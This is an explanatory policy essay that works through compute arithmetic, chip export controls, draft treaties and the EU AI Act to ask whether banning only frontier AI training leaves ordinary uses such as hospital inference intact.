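# Whether restricting only frontier AI training spares ordinary economic uses

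## Training, running and adapting AI models

Advanced AI systems run on specialised computer chips, so a government can try to limit who builds such systems by limiting who gets the chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *What you need to know about AI chips*, by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, outlines the history of these restrictions. Under some narrower proposals, suppliers would withhold only the computing power for the very large computations that produce the most capable models. An excluded state, meaning one to which suppliers refuse some or all advanced AI chips or services, could still use AI in its offices, schools and hospitals. Whether a restriction can block the training of the most capable models while allowing these ordinary uses depends first on what each requires of the hardware.

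### From raw text to a hospital

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with a program that uses them to predict the next token in a text. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. One example is a model with 70 billion parameters, a moderate size, that will eventually write discharge summaries in a hospital.

A language model's developer begins by collecting and cleaning perhaps 15 trillion tokens of text, mostly from public sources. The model's weights start out random, so its first predictions are worthless. The training software runs a stretch of text through the model, compares each predicted token with the real one, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this through the whole collection. This process, called pre-training, gives the model its general knowledge.

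A pre-trained model can continue any text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer refines it with example conversations, human ratings of its answers, practice with tools, and problems whose solutions a computer can check. A law journal article, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, describes such refinements as taking far less compute than pre-training. The gap has probably narrowed since. OpenAI, announcing a leading 2026 model in *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "big bets" on reinforcement learning (training by reward) and alignment alongside pre-training. Both stages change the weights, and the term "training run" covers both. But published estimates usually count only the final pre-training run and leave out earlier test runs and later refinements.

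The hospital now has a general model that was not trained on the hospital's forms or abbreviations. Its engineers fine-tune the model on several thousand of the hospital's past summaries. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular language, task or field, and it costs a small fraction of what the original training did.

After training, the model's weights stay fixed. Running a trained model to get answers or actions from it is called inference. For example, when a doctor submits the notes on a patient, the model produces a summary one token at a time. Nearly everything the public thinks of as using AI is inference.

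### Two rules of thumb

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a pair of numbers, and the size of a computation is measured in FLOP. FLOPS, or FLOP per second, measures speed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide block on training runs above a set size. It distinguishes the two units because a limit in FLOP applies to a single training run, whereas a limit in FLOPS applies to a chip or a whole data centre.

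Two approximations are enough for most of the calculations that policy needs:

- Training takes about 6 × parameters × training tokens, in FLOP.
- Running takes about 2 × active parameters, in FLOP, for each token.

The 2 comes from the two operations the chip performs per weight for each token, multiplying by the weight and adding the product to a running total. Training adds a second pass, backwards through the model, to find how much each weight contributed to the error. That pass takes about four operations per weight, which brings the total to about six.

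The word "active" matters because many recent models use only some of their weights to process each token. A model with a trillion parameters might use 50 billion per token. The amount of arithmetic, including in training, depends on those 50 billion, but the full trillion must fit in memory. Both rules underestimate the computation for very long texts.

Pre-training the 70-billion-parameter model, which uses all its weights for every token, on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning it on 50 million tokens of hospital records takes 2.1 × 10^19 FLOP, or 300,000 times less. Producing a summary takes about 5 × 10^14 FLOP if the model reads and writes a total of 3,500 tokens. An H100, the 2022 Nvidia chip used here as the unit for counting chips, performs about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so it would take about half a second to do the arithmetic for one summary.

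Dividing the first rule by the second shows that, for a model of any size, inference compute equals training compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on, in this case 45 trillion. A hospital that produces 2,000 summaries a day would need more than 17,000 years to reach that total. A chatbot with 300 million daily users, each accounting for 1,500 tokens a day, would need 100 days. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* makes the stronger claim that cumulative inference can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude for systems deployed at scale. At the chatbot's rate, exceeding it by even one order of magnitude would take almost three years, so "several" implies much heavier use per person than ordinary chat.

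### Clusters, links and memory

A single H100 running at full speed would take 200 years to pre-train the hospital's model. Developers therefore divide the work among thousands of chips in one facility, called a training cluster. Each group of chips processes its own share of the text and computes corrections to the weights. All the groups must combine their corrections before any of them can start the next step. If the links between the chips are slow, expensive hardware sits idle at each of the many steps in a long run.

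Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore call the speed of these links crucial for large clusters. Jung (2025), in *Compute Can't Handle the Truth*, goes further, writing that communication between chips often takes up most of the running time at large scale. Jung works at Panmnesia, which develops memory and interconnect technology, and so has a commercial reason to stress this, but few engineers would dispute the general point.

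The hospital's requests don't depend on one another in this way, so one machine can summarise one patient's notes while a machine in another city handles the next. Memory matters more for inference. The chip needs enough memory to hold the weights and the working data for each request, and it needs high memory bandwidth, which is the rate at which data moves from memory to the processor.

This is because a model produces an answer in two stages, as Move the Needle's *Why does AI need so much memory to answer a question?* (2026) explains. In the first, the chip processes the whole prompt, many tokens at once, and makes fairly full use of its calculating power. In the second, it generates the answer one token at a time and has to fetch the active weights from memory again for each token.

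An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a set of specifications from a chip research firm. The hospital's model occupies 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which is too much for the chip, but at 8 bits it occupies 70 gigabytes and fits with little room left over. Reading those 70 gigabytes takes about 21 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.14 milliseconds. With a single user, the chip's arithmetic units would therefore be idle more than 99% of the time. Providers reduce this idle time by handling many requests together, so that one reading of the weights serves all of them. But each request needs its own working data, so memory also limits how many requests a chip can handle at once.

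This makes FLOP per second a poor guide to how well a chip runs models. Nvidia's H200 performs the same number of operations a second as the H100, but SemiAnalysis lists it with 141 gigabytes of memory and 4.8 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth. Its memory alone lets it generate text about 40% faster. Epoch AI finds that memory bandwidth, not computing speed, is often the bottleneck in inference. The world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

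Fast links still matter for inference. A model too large for one chip has to be spread over several, which must exchange data for every token. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, therefore compares chips on communication between them as well as on memory. Training also needs plenty of memory. Fine-tuning all the weights of the hospital's model takes only about 15 hours of computation for one H100 running at 40% of its peak speed, but the software must store several extra numbers for each weight, more than a terabyte in all. The engineers would need about 16 chips to hold this data, and would finish in an hour.

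### From FLOP to chips

A figure such as 10^26 FLOP is easier to understand when converted into hardware. Chips in a large training run operate well below their peak speed, partly because of communication delays, and 40% of peak is a reasonable assumption. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, so over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, it contributes 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Dividing the size of the run by that number gives the number of chips required.

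| Run | Size in FLOP | H100s needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's model (pre-training) | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2,000 |
| GPT-4 | about 2.6 × 10^25 | 8,300 |
| Reference run | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26 | 160,000 |
| Reference run | 10^27 | 320,000 |

The figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, is calculated from the hardware used to train it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI used around 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, and Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that one H100 is equivalent to about three A100s. Josh You also estimates that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips "and likely more", which is compatible with the table's 320,000.

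Epoch AI gives the H100's release price as $34,000 and the power draw of an AI chip at full load as around 1,000 watts. On those figures, the chips for the 10^26 run cost about $1.1 billion and draw about 32 megawatts. The 10^27 run needs ten times as much money and power.

As of July 2026, the largest known training run was that of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which Epoch AI puts at approximately 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A newer model may well have passed it. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has said GPT-6 Astra was the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips. The chips were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. SemiAnalysis lists a Blackwell B200 at 9,000 trillion operations a second with 4-bit numbers. Epoch AI's rule is that halving the precision roughly doubles the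 speed, so a B200 would perform about 2,250 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, a little over twice as many as an H100. A hundred thousand B200s running at 40% of that speed for 90 days would perform about 7 × 10^26 FLOP. The length of the run is an assumption, and a month would give a third of that total.

The conversion also depends on training time and number format. A developer who can wait 180 days needs half as many chips, and training with 8-bit numbers roughly halves the number again. Facilities are also growing quickly. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) refers to runs in a single month, and 20 runs of that size use about as much compute as training Grok 4. Lee expected Colossus 2, a site in Tennessee that Epoch AI now ranks as the largest AI data centre in the world, to more than double the monthly figure by the end of 2026.

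### Four ways for a state to use AI

The hospital could get its summaries by several routes, and they differ in who holds the chips and who holds the weights.

A country could run the model on chips that it, one of its ministries or a domestic company owns. The owner decides what the chips do, and after delivery a foreign supplier has little influence over them except through spare parts and software. Few countries have many such chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, which leaves less than a fifth for all other countries.

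Cloud rental means renting chips in someone else's data centre and choosing what to run on them. A customer with enough money can train models this way as well as run them. The provider can see how many chips the customer has rented and for how long, and can end the contract.

With API access, the hospital doesn't handle chips or weights. It sends requests to a model running on the provider's machines and receives the answers. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Astra this way, both directly and through Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* notes that the weights are not public. This is the simplest arrangement for the hospital, but patients' notes leave its premises and the provider can refuse service to a customer or a whole country.

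The remaining route is to download an open-weight model, such as the recent Chinese model GLM 5.3, whose weights anyone can copy and run on their own machines. The hospital can fine-tune the weights as it likes, and no one can recall them once people have copied them. Downloading a model saves the hospital the cost of training one, but it still needs chips to run the model and bears the full cost of inference.

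The number of these routes open to an excluded state depends on whether its possible suppliers act together. They can do so through a supplier club, a group of exporting states that agree on what they will not sell and to whom. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear materials and equipment. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which Al Ramiah and colleagues cite as one precedent for governing computing power, covers conventional arms and goods with both civil and military uses. Members agree on common lists and guidelines, and each government then grants or refuses export licences under its own law. This is meant to keep one member from selling what another has refused. A club for AI could cover only chips, or also cloud rental and API access.

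## The argument for restricting only frontier training

If a supplier club refused a state all advanced chips, cloud rental and API access, it would keep AI from that state's hospitals as well as from its most ambitious developers. Narrower proposals therefore restrict only frontier training, meaning training at the scale of the day's most capable models. They usually set a training-compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which governments ban, license or monitor a training run. Defenders say this spares ordinary economic uses, meaning running and adapting models for civil work.

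The defenders rarely spell out every step. In full, the argument has five premises:

1. A training-compute threshold separates the dangerous models from the rest.
2. Suppliers can enforce the threshold without withholding the chips and services that other work needs.
3. Ordinary economic uses need neither a training run above the threshold nor enough computing power to trigger the control.
4. Excluded states can still obtain models to run.
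5. A denial that leaves ordinary economic uses alone is easier to justify than one that does not.

The argument's conclusion is that denying excluded states only frontier training is easier to justify than denying them advanced chips and AI services altogether, because they can still use AI for ordinary economic purposes.

### Who makes the argument

The most detailed plan of this kind is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Its goal is to stop anyone from building an AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP but let its members keep running existing models. The draft also allows exceptions to the ban for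 fields such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Members could keep clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, which is more than enough to run the hospital's 70-billion-parameter model.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They settle for limiting training compute, which a regulator can estimate in FLOP before a planned run starts. Al Ramiah and colleagues also settle for limiting compute, but because they worry that tests of a finished model can miss dangers nobody thought to test for.

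The case for leaving inference alone is partly practical. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Inspectors can find a facility that large far more easily than every small cluster. Barnett, who also worked on the draft treaty, makes a political argument too, that people who can keep using the AI they already have will lose less from a halt and resist it less.

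But Barnett permits inference only because he judges that existing models are not catastrophically dangerous. Once someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to watch or control the small clusters that could run it. Scher and colleagues accept this too, writing that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much just by being run. Models have improved a lot since then, so the permission to run any existing model needs reassessing.

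The permission also applies mainly to members, whose chips inspectors can check. Under the draft, members would by default refuse to sell AI chips to non-members. They would also need authorisation to sell them other computer chips made with 28-nanometre or newer technology, including the processors in ordinary laptops and phones. Non-members could still rent chips in members' data centres and use models through an API, although Scher and colleagues say the coalition could cut off that access too. Excluded states would therefore face restrictions on buying chips as well as the threshold on training runs.

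*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), a proposal by a former OpenAI employee, makes a similar division. Under it, the United States and its allies would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and keep outsiders from undermining the rules. Governments would monitor the companies that use the most cloud computing, and O'Keefe expects this to impose "few constraints on the vast majority of AI development". Member states that gain little from AI by default could receive subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, or computing capacity reserved for inference. States that refuse the rules could lose access to chips, large amounts of cloud capacity and the weights of high-risk models.

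O'Keefe also sees a problem with sharing chips and weights, because a state can leave the agreement and keep them. This gives the club a reason to prefer services that it can switch off, even when the recipient wants them only for hospitals and schools.

Governments that control chip exports usually make a looser claim. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, Sullivan (2023), then the US national security adviser, described a "small yard and high fence" around a few important technologies. He said the restrictions covered only a narrow slice of technology and denied that they amounted to a technology blockade. Export Compliance Daily's *Biden Admin Favors Balanced Approach on China Trade, Official Says* (2024) reports that he used much the same language eighteen months later. He did not promise on either occasion that buyers in China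 could have any chip as long as they trained nothing large. His statements support the fifth premise, that a narrow denial is easier to defend, but they don't specify what the narrow slice contains.

### Three meanings of "spares"

A defender who says that a control spares ordinary use may mean any of three things:

- **Aim:** the government does not intend to restrict ordinary use.
- **Legal coverage:** the rule does not apply to ordinary use, or to the chips and services it needs.
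- **Practical effect:** people end up with no less ordinary use than they would otherwise have had.

Being subject to an export rule is different from losing access to computing because of it. When the United States extended its chip controls in October 2023, it required licences for some countries mainly to stop them passing chips on to others. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes US export controls, announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) that it would presume in favour of approving those licences. A hospital in one of these countries is therefore subject to the rule but will probably get its chips. If the hospital instead buys API access from a local company, it is not subject to the rule itself, but it loses its service if the company cannot replace its chips.

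The same announcement addresses the controls' aim, legal coverage and practical effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security quotes Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, on their aim, a "clear focus on military applications". It also announces an exemption for chips in consumer applications, which limits the legal coverage. As for the practical effect, Raimondo promises to minimise any unintended impact on trade, which implies that she expected some.

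Raimondo also said that the vast majority of semiconductors would remain unrestricted, according to Axios' *Biden administration announces new restrictions on exporting AI chips to China* (2023). But most semiconductors go into products such as cars, phones and household appliances, and cannot run a large language model at a useful speed. A rule could therefore leave almost all semiconductors unrestricted and still cover every chip suitable for running a hospital's language model.

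A November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) shows a wider gap between aim and coverage. BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they cannot import. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes the rule as a step to limit China's ability to train its best models with American chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) also gives the training of advanced models as the target. The press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the bureau supports the worldwide use of American technology for "legitimate commercial purposes".

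The rule's trigger, however, is an amount of computing power. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will supply more than a set amount to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, gives the amount as 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power in US export rules. TPP is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the trigger equals roughly 760 H100s.

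At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. A large company could use the same number to run a customer-service model. One reason to set the trigger low is that a developer might otherwise split a large project among many data centres, or use the chips for smaller but still valuable training runs. But a low trigger means the rule also covers inference. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, because it does not consider them the same threat to national security. BIS would not have needed this exemption if the rule applied only to training.

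Even the claim that the restriction is aimed only at frontier training is doubtful when a club of states uses access to chips to induce others to join. Scher and colleagues describe the right to own AI chips, and to keep using them under supervision, as an incentive to become a member. This incentive works only if staying outside puts a state at a disadvantage, and for a state with no frontier developers, much of that disadvantage would fall on ordinary uses. A defender can reply that such a state need only join and accept inspections. That may be a good reply, but it justifies denying chips to non-members on the grounds that they can join, rather than on the grounds that the restriction is narrow.

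### Any model, no new chips

A state could be allowed to run any AI model, including the most capable, but be barred from buying new chips and unable to make them or rent them abroad. Its suppliers would not object to its hospitals using AI, and no law would limit what it did with the chips it already owned. Whether this spares the state's ordinary uses of AI depends on what "spares" means.

Restricting only frontier training is meant to spare ordinary economic uses. Whether it legally spares them depends on how one describes the rule, which leaves every use of a model lawful but forbids buying the equipment. A defender could truthfully say that the state faces no restriction on using AI, but a hospital that wanted to start using AI next year could still be held back by the ban on buying equipment.

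The practical effect depends on how long the existing chips last and how fast demand grows. Suppose the state owns 10,000 H100s, all busy with ordinary work, and a tenth of those still working fail or wear out each year. That rate is generous, since Scher and colleagues say AI chips typically last only a few years. Suppose also that demand for computing power grows by 50% a year. After five years the state has about 5,900 chips left and needs about 76,000, so it can meet less than 8% of the demand.

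Better models and software could close some of this gap. Closing all of it would require each remaining chip to do two-thirds more useful work every year than the year before. The state's freedom to run any model helps, because a newer, smaller model may do the same task with less computation. Gains of that size are quite possible for a fixed task, such as the hospital's discharge summaries. Such gains are less likely to be enough if doctors also want the model to check test results and plan treatments, which takes more computation per patient.

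The answer also depends on the baseline. Compared with today, the state's ordinary use might hold steady for some years, or even grow. Compared with what it would have had without the denial, it falls behind as soon as it would have bought more chips. The second comparison is the right one for judging a policy's harm, since a hospital that never gets a useful system has lost something even if it had none before. The two comparisons differ sharply for a state that owns hardly any chips, because it is allowed to run every model but has almost no hardware to run them on.

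The MIRI draft partly accounts for this problem. It would let the coalition cap the world's production of AI chips, but Scher and colleagues want any cap to leave room for members to replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses. Non-members have the same need, and the draft meets it only through foreign services. Non-members differ from the state in the thought experiment because they have access to those services.

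### When a premise fails

The conclusion is that restricting only frontier training spares ordinary uses and is easier to justify. These are two separate claims, and a false premise may undermine only one of them.

The threshold might fail to separate dangerous models from the rest, perhaps because a developer finds a way to build one with far less computation. The restriction would still spare ordinary uses such as the hospital's summaries, but it would prevent less danger and so be hard to justify, however little it burdens anyone. The suppliers would probably also tighten it. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, and concludes that governments would have to lower the threshold if dangerous models could be trained below it. A lower threshold would come closer to restricting ordinary training, and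 a control on inference would affect ordinary use directly.

If some ordinary uses need a training run above the threshold, the conclusion fails for those uses but can still hold for the others. The suppliers might also be able to make an exception, as the MIRI draft does for medical technology. However, someone must inspect and approve the project for an exception to be made, and an excluded state may get neither inspection nor approval.

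A state that lost access to foreign models could still use open-weight models it had already downloaded, or train its own below the threshold. These would probably be worse than the models it had lost, and the gap might widen with time. But the state needs only one adequate source of models, so the fourth premise is stronger than the argument requires.

The argument depends more on the claim that suppliers can enforce the threshold without withholding what other work needs. It can still hold if suppliers withhold only chips, because a hospital can manage without its own if a foreign provider reliably runs the model for it. Barnett recommends restricting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and steering them towards cloud access, which keeps the chips in a few large facilities that governments can track. But if the suppliers withhold both chips and services, the state is left with the chips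 it already has and any it can make or smuggle. Even members of the MIRI coalition would have to switch off their chips if inspectors could not rule out forbidden training, which would also stop ordinary inference on them.

The fifth premise is about what morally follows from the denial's narrowness, not whether the denial spares anyone, so measuring chips or FLOP cannot settle it. Someone could accept that hospitals and schools keep all the AI they need and still dispute the premise because they think it wrong for a few states to decide who may build the most capable models. Someone else might dispute it because they would support a far broader denial if the danger seemed great enough.

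## Training-compute thresholds and the work that falls below them

The defenders' first premise is that a training-compute threshold separates the dangerous models from the rest. The threshold has to be low enough to stop the training runs that would produce dangerous models, yet well above anything that weather services, laboratories and hospitals would train for themselves. Published proposals would ban training above thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The effect on ordinary work depends heavily on which threshold in that thousandfold range a supplier club chooses.

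### The proposed lines

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four concentrate on verification and do not specify a numerical compute threshold. The other four are the MIRI draft, Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal (which Koopmanschap co-wrote), *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues (2025), and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The table adds the European Union's AI Act, which is already law and does not ban any training run, however large.

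| Proposal or law | Ban on training runs above | Licence, monitoring or extra duties above | Limits on processing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP per second, ban above 10^19 |
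| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^18 FLOP per second, ban above 10^20 |
| EU AI Act | None | 10^25 FLOP | None |

A 90-day training run needs about 320 H100s to reach 10^24 FLOP, 3,200 to reach 10^25 and 320,000 to reach 10^27. The limits on processing speed are stricter than they look. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence at 10^17 FLOP per second, which is equivalent to about 100 H100s, and the limit applies to chips that run a model as well as chips that train one. Their plan also requires a licence for modifications that make a model more capable, regardless of how much compute they use. A regulator could read "more capable" to include a hospital's fine-tuning.

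### The MIRI draft's three lines

Scher and colleagues set the ban's threshold at 10^24 FLOP because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they think a limit set too high would do far more harm than one set too low. The threshold is slightly below the training compute of models that were near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They did not expect models below it to be dangerous with the algorithms of the time, but they wanted a margin in case algorithms improved.

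The monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP is meant to leave hobbyists and small laboratories alone. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the draft allows outside monitored facilities, would take about a week to reach it, assuming 8-bit numbers and half of peak speed. The same chips would take two years to reach the threshold for the ban. Models trained with about 10^22 FLOP had so far appeared harmless, and the coalition would test models trained above the monitoring threshold to see whether that was changing.

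Training runs above 10^22 FLOP need prior approval, which is stricter than the term "monitored" suggests. Before starting, the developer must submit its code, data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must both approve the run in writing, and the run may use only techniques on an approved list. In practice, a weather service in a third country would need permission from two foreign governments for such a run.

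A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that already exist when the agreement begins. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of them had openly released weights. Governments could not stop people from running those models, but Scher and colleagues think governments could stop anyone from changing them substantially.

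This leaves plenty of room for ordinary fine-tuning. At six operations per parameter per token, the hospital could train its 70-billion-parameter model on 24 billion tokens before reaching even the monitoring threshold. The hospital's records contain only 50 million tokens. Adapting a model to a national language can take far more text than that.

The rules for members would also affect excluded states. Chips that an excluded state rented in a member's data centre would be monitored in the same way. If the state trained a model above the threshold on its own chips, the draft would allow members to respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force.

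### Which models each line covers

Developers of specialised models seldom publish a FLOP figure, but they often report enough to calculate one. Google DeepMind trained its weather model GraphCast for about four weeks on 32 Google TPU v4 chips, each with a peak speed of 275 trillion operations a second. Assuming the chips ran at 40% of that speed, the run took roughly 9 × 10^21 FLOP. OpenAI trained the largest original version of its speech transcription model, Whisper, on 680,000 hours of audio. The model has 1.55 billion parameters, processes 50 steps per second of audio and went through the data up to three times, so the training rule gives about 3 × 10^21 FLOP.

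| Model | Use | Training compute in FLOP | Strictest line crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (2021) | Predicting protein structures | about 3 × 10^21 | None |
| Whisper (2022) | Transcribing speech | about 3 × 10^21 | None |
| GraphCast (2023) | Forecasting weather | about 9 × 10^21 | None, but close to MIRI's monitoring line |
| GPT-3 (2020) | General language | about 3 × 10^23 | MIRI's monitoring line |
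| ESM3 (2024) | Designing proteins | 1.1 × 10^24 | MIRI's ban |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | General language | about 3 × 10^24 | MIRI's ban |
| The hospital's model | General language | 6.3 × 10^24 | MIRI's ban |
| GPT-4 (2023) | General language | about 2.1 × 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues' ban |
| Grok 4 (2025) | General language | about 5 × 10^26 | Al Ramiah and colleagues' ban |

GPT-4 and Grok 4 also exceed the threshold for MIRI's ban. The figure for GPT-4 is Epoch AI's estimate, a little below the 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP calculated from leaked hardware data. All the specialised models in the table fall below 10^25 FLOP, most of them by a factor of a thousand or more, so a threshold at or above that level would not cover them. Miotti's and Aguirre's bans at 10^27 FLOP would not have stopped even Grok 4, although both plans would have required a licence for it.

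A threshold of 10^24 FLOP separates dangerous work from the rest much less cleanly. ESM3, which designs proteins and is not a general assistant, falls just above it. The MIRI draft's exceptions for medical and other safe projects could cover a model like this, but then an official would have to judge whether each project is dangerous, and the FLOP figure would only determine which projects are reviewed.

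*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using thresholds as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. It argues that training near the frontier costs millions of dollars, so a filter can leave small companies and universities alone. For an excluded state that is offered no such scrutiny, the filter would be the final decision.

General language models are harder to divide into civil and dangerous ones, because the same model can write discharge summaries and computer attacks. A model's average error falls fairly smoothly as training compute increases, but compute does not predict when the model will acquire a particular skill. The smaller versions of GPT-3, for instance, scored near zero on arithmetic, and scores jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the way tests are scored. Even so, a regulator cannot tell from a FLOP figure which abilities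 a model has, and running a trained model for longer may improve its performance without adding to that figure.

### The European line in force

The AI Act applies its threshold only to general-purpose models, so GraphCast and Whisper would be outside it whatever their size. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its provider must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

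The Act also counts compute more broadly than most published estimates do. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that the Act's total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. A developer who used 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 2 × 10^24 to have another model write practice problems would therefore exceed the threshold, even though writing those problems is inference. The regulator relies on developers to report these totals, and Ansari finds that the EU has no independent technical means of checking them.

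The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Amendments adopted in May postponed other parts of the law, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

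Political pressure has been to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted this to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). Ansari cites expert advice to raise it to 10^26. The Commission can change the threshold by itself, and a review was among its priorities for 2026, as LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports. But in April it had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

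### Why a fixed line decays

A regulator who wants a threshold to cover only the largest current training runs has to raise it as developers build bigger clusters. Ansari estimates that frontier training compute doubles about every six months, or quadruples every year. At that rate, a threshold that starts at 10^26 FLOP would have to rise to 6.4 × 10^27 after three years to keep up. A regulator who wants to keep a particular capability out of reach has to lower the threshold instead, because better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

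How far the compute threshold would have to fall to hold back a capability depends on how fast algorithms improve. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives an older estimate that algorithmic progress is equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year. Scher and colleagues use threefold a year, the low end of the threefold to sixtyfold range that Barnett cites.

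If the compute needed falls threefold a year, it falls by a factor of 27 in three years. The 10^26 FLOP threshold would then have to drop to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less than the compute used to pre-train the hospital's model. At tenfold a year, the threshold would have to drop to 10^23 FLOP, less than the compute used to train GPT-3, and at sixtyfold, to 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in two weeks.

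Sixtyfold progress three years in a row is hard to believe, but threefold a year looks cautious. DeepSeek-V3 outscored the original GPT-4 on most standard tests less than two years after GPT-4's release, using about a seventh of the training compute. That works out at about threefold a year, without counting DeepSeek-V3's better performance. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

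Civil developers can use the better algorithms too, so a falling threshold does not necessarily come closer to their work. If weather models benefited at the same rate, a forecast of GraphCast's quality would also need 27 times less compute after three years and would stay as far below the threshold as before. An excluded state could keep training today's civil models indefinitely, but it would hit the threshold when it wanted better ones.

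There are signs that researchers would want better protein models. ESM3 took about 350 times as much training compute as AlphaFold 2, released three years earlier. The two models do different jobs, so the comparison doesn't establish a trend, but it suggests how quickly a scientific field can increase its use of compute when larger models prove useful. If the threshold fell threefold a year from 10^26 operations, a protein model trained with as much compute as ESM3 would exceed it after a little more than four years.

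The lower threshold would also be harder to enforce without inspecting ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can find most undisguised facilities with the power of 10,000 H100s or more, because their cooling equipment is unusual for buildings of that size. A facility with 1,000 H100s uses the kind of chillers found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller facilities.

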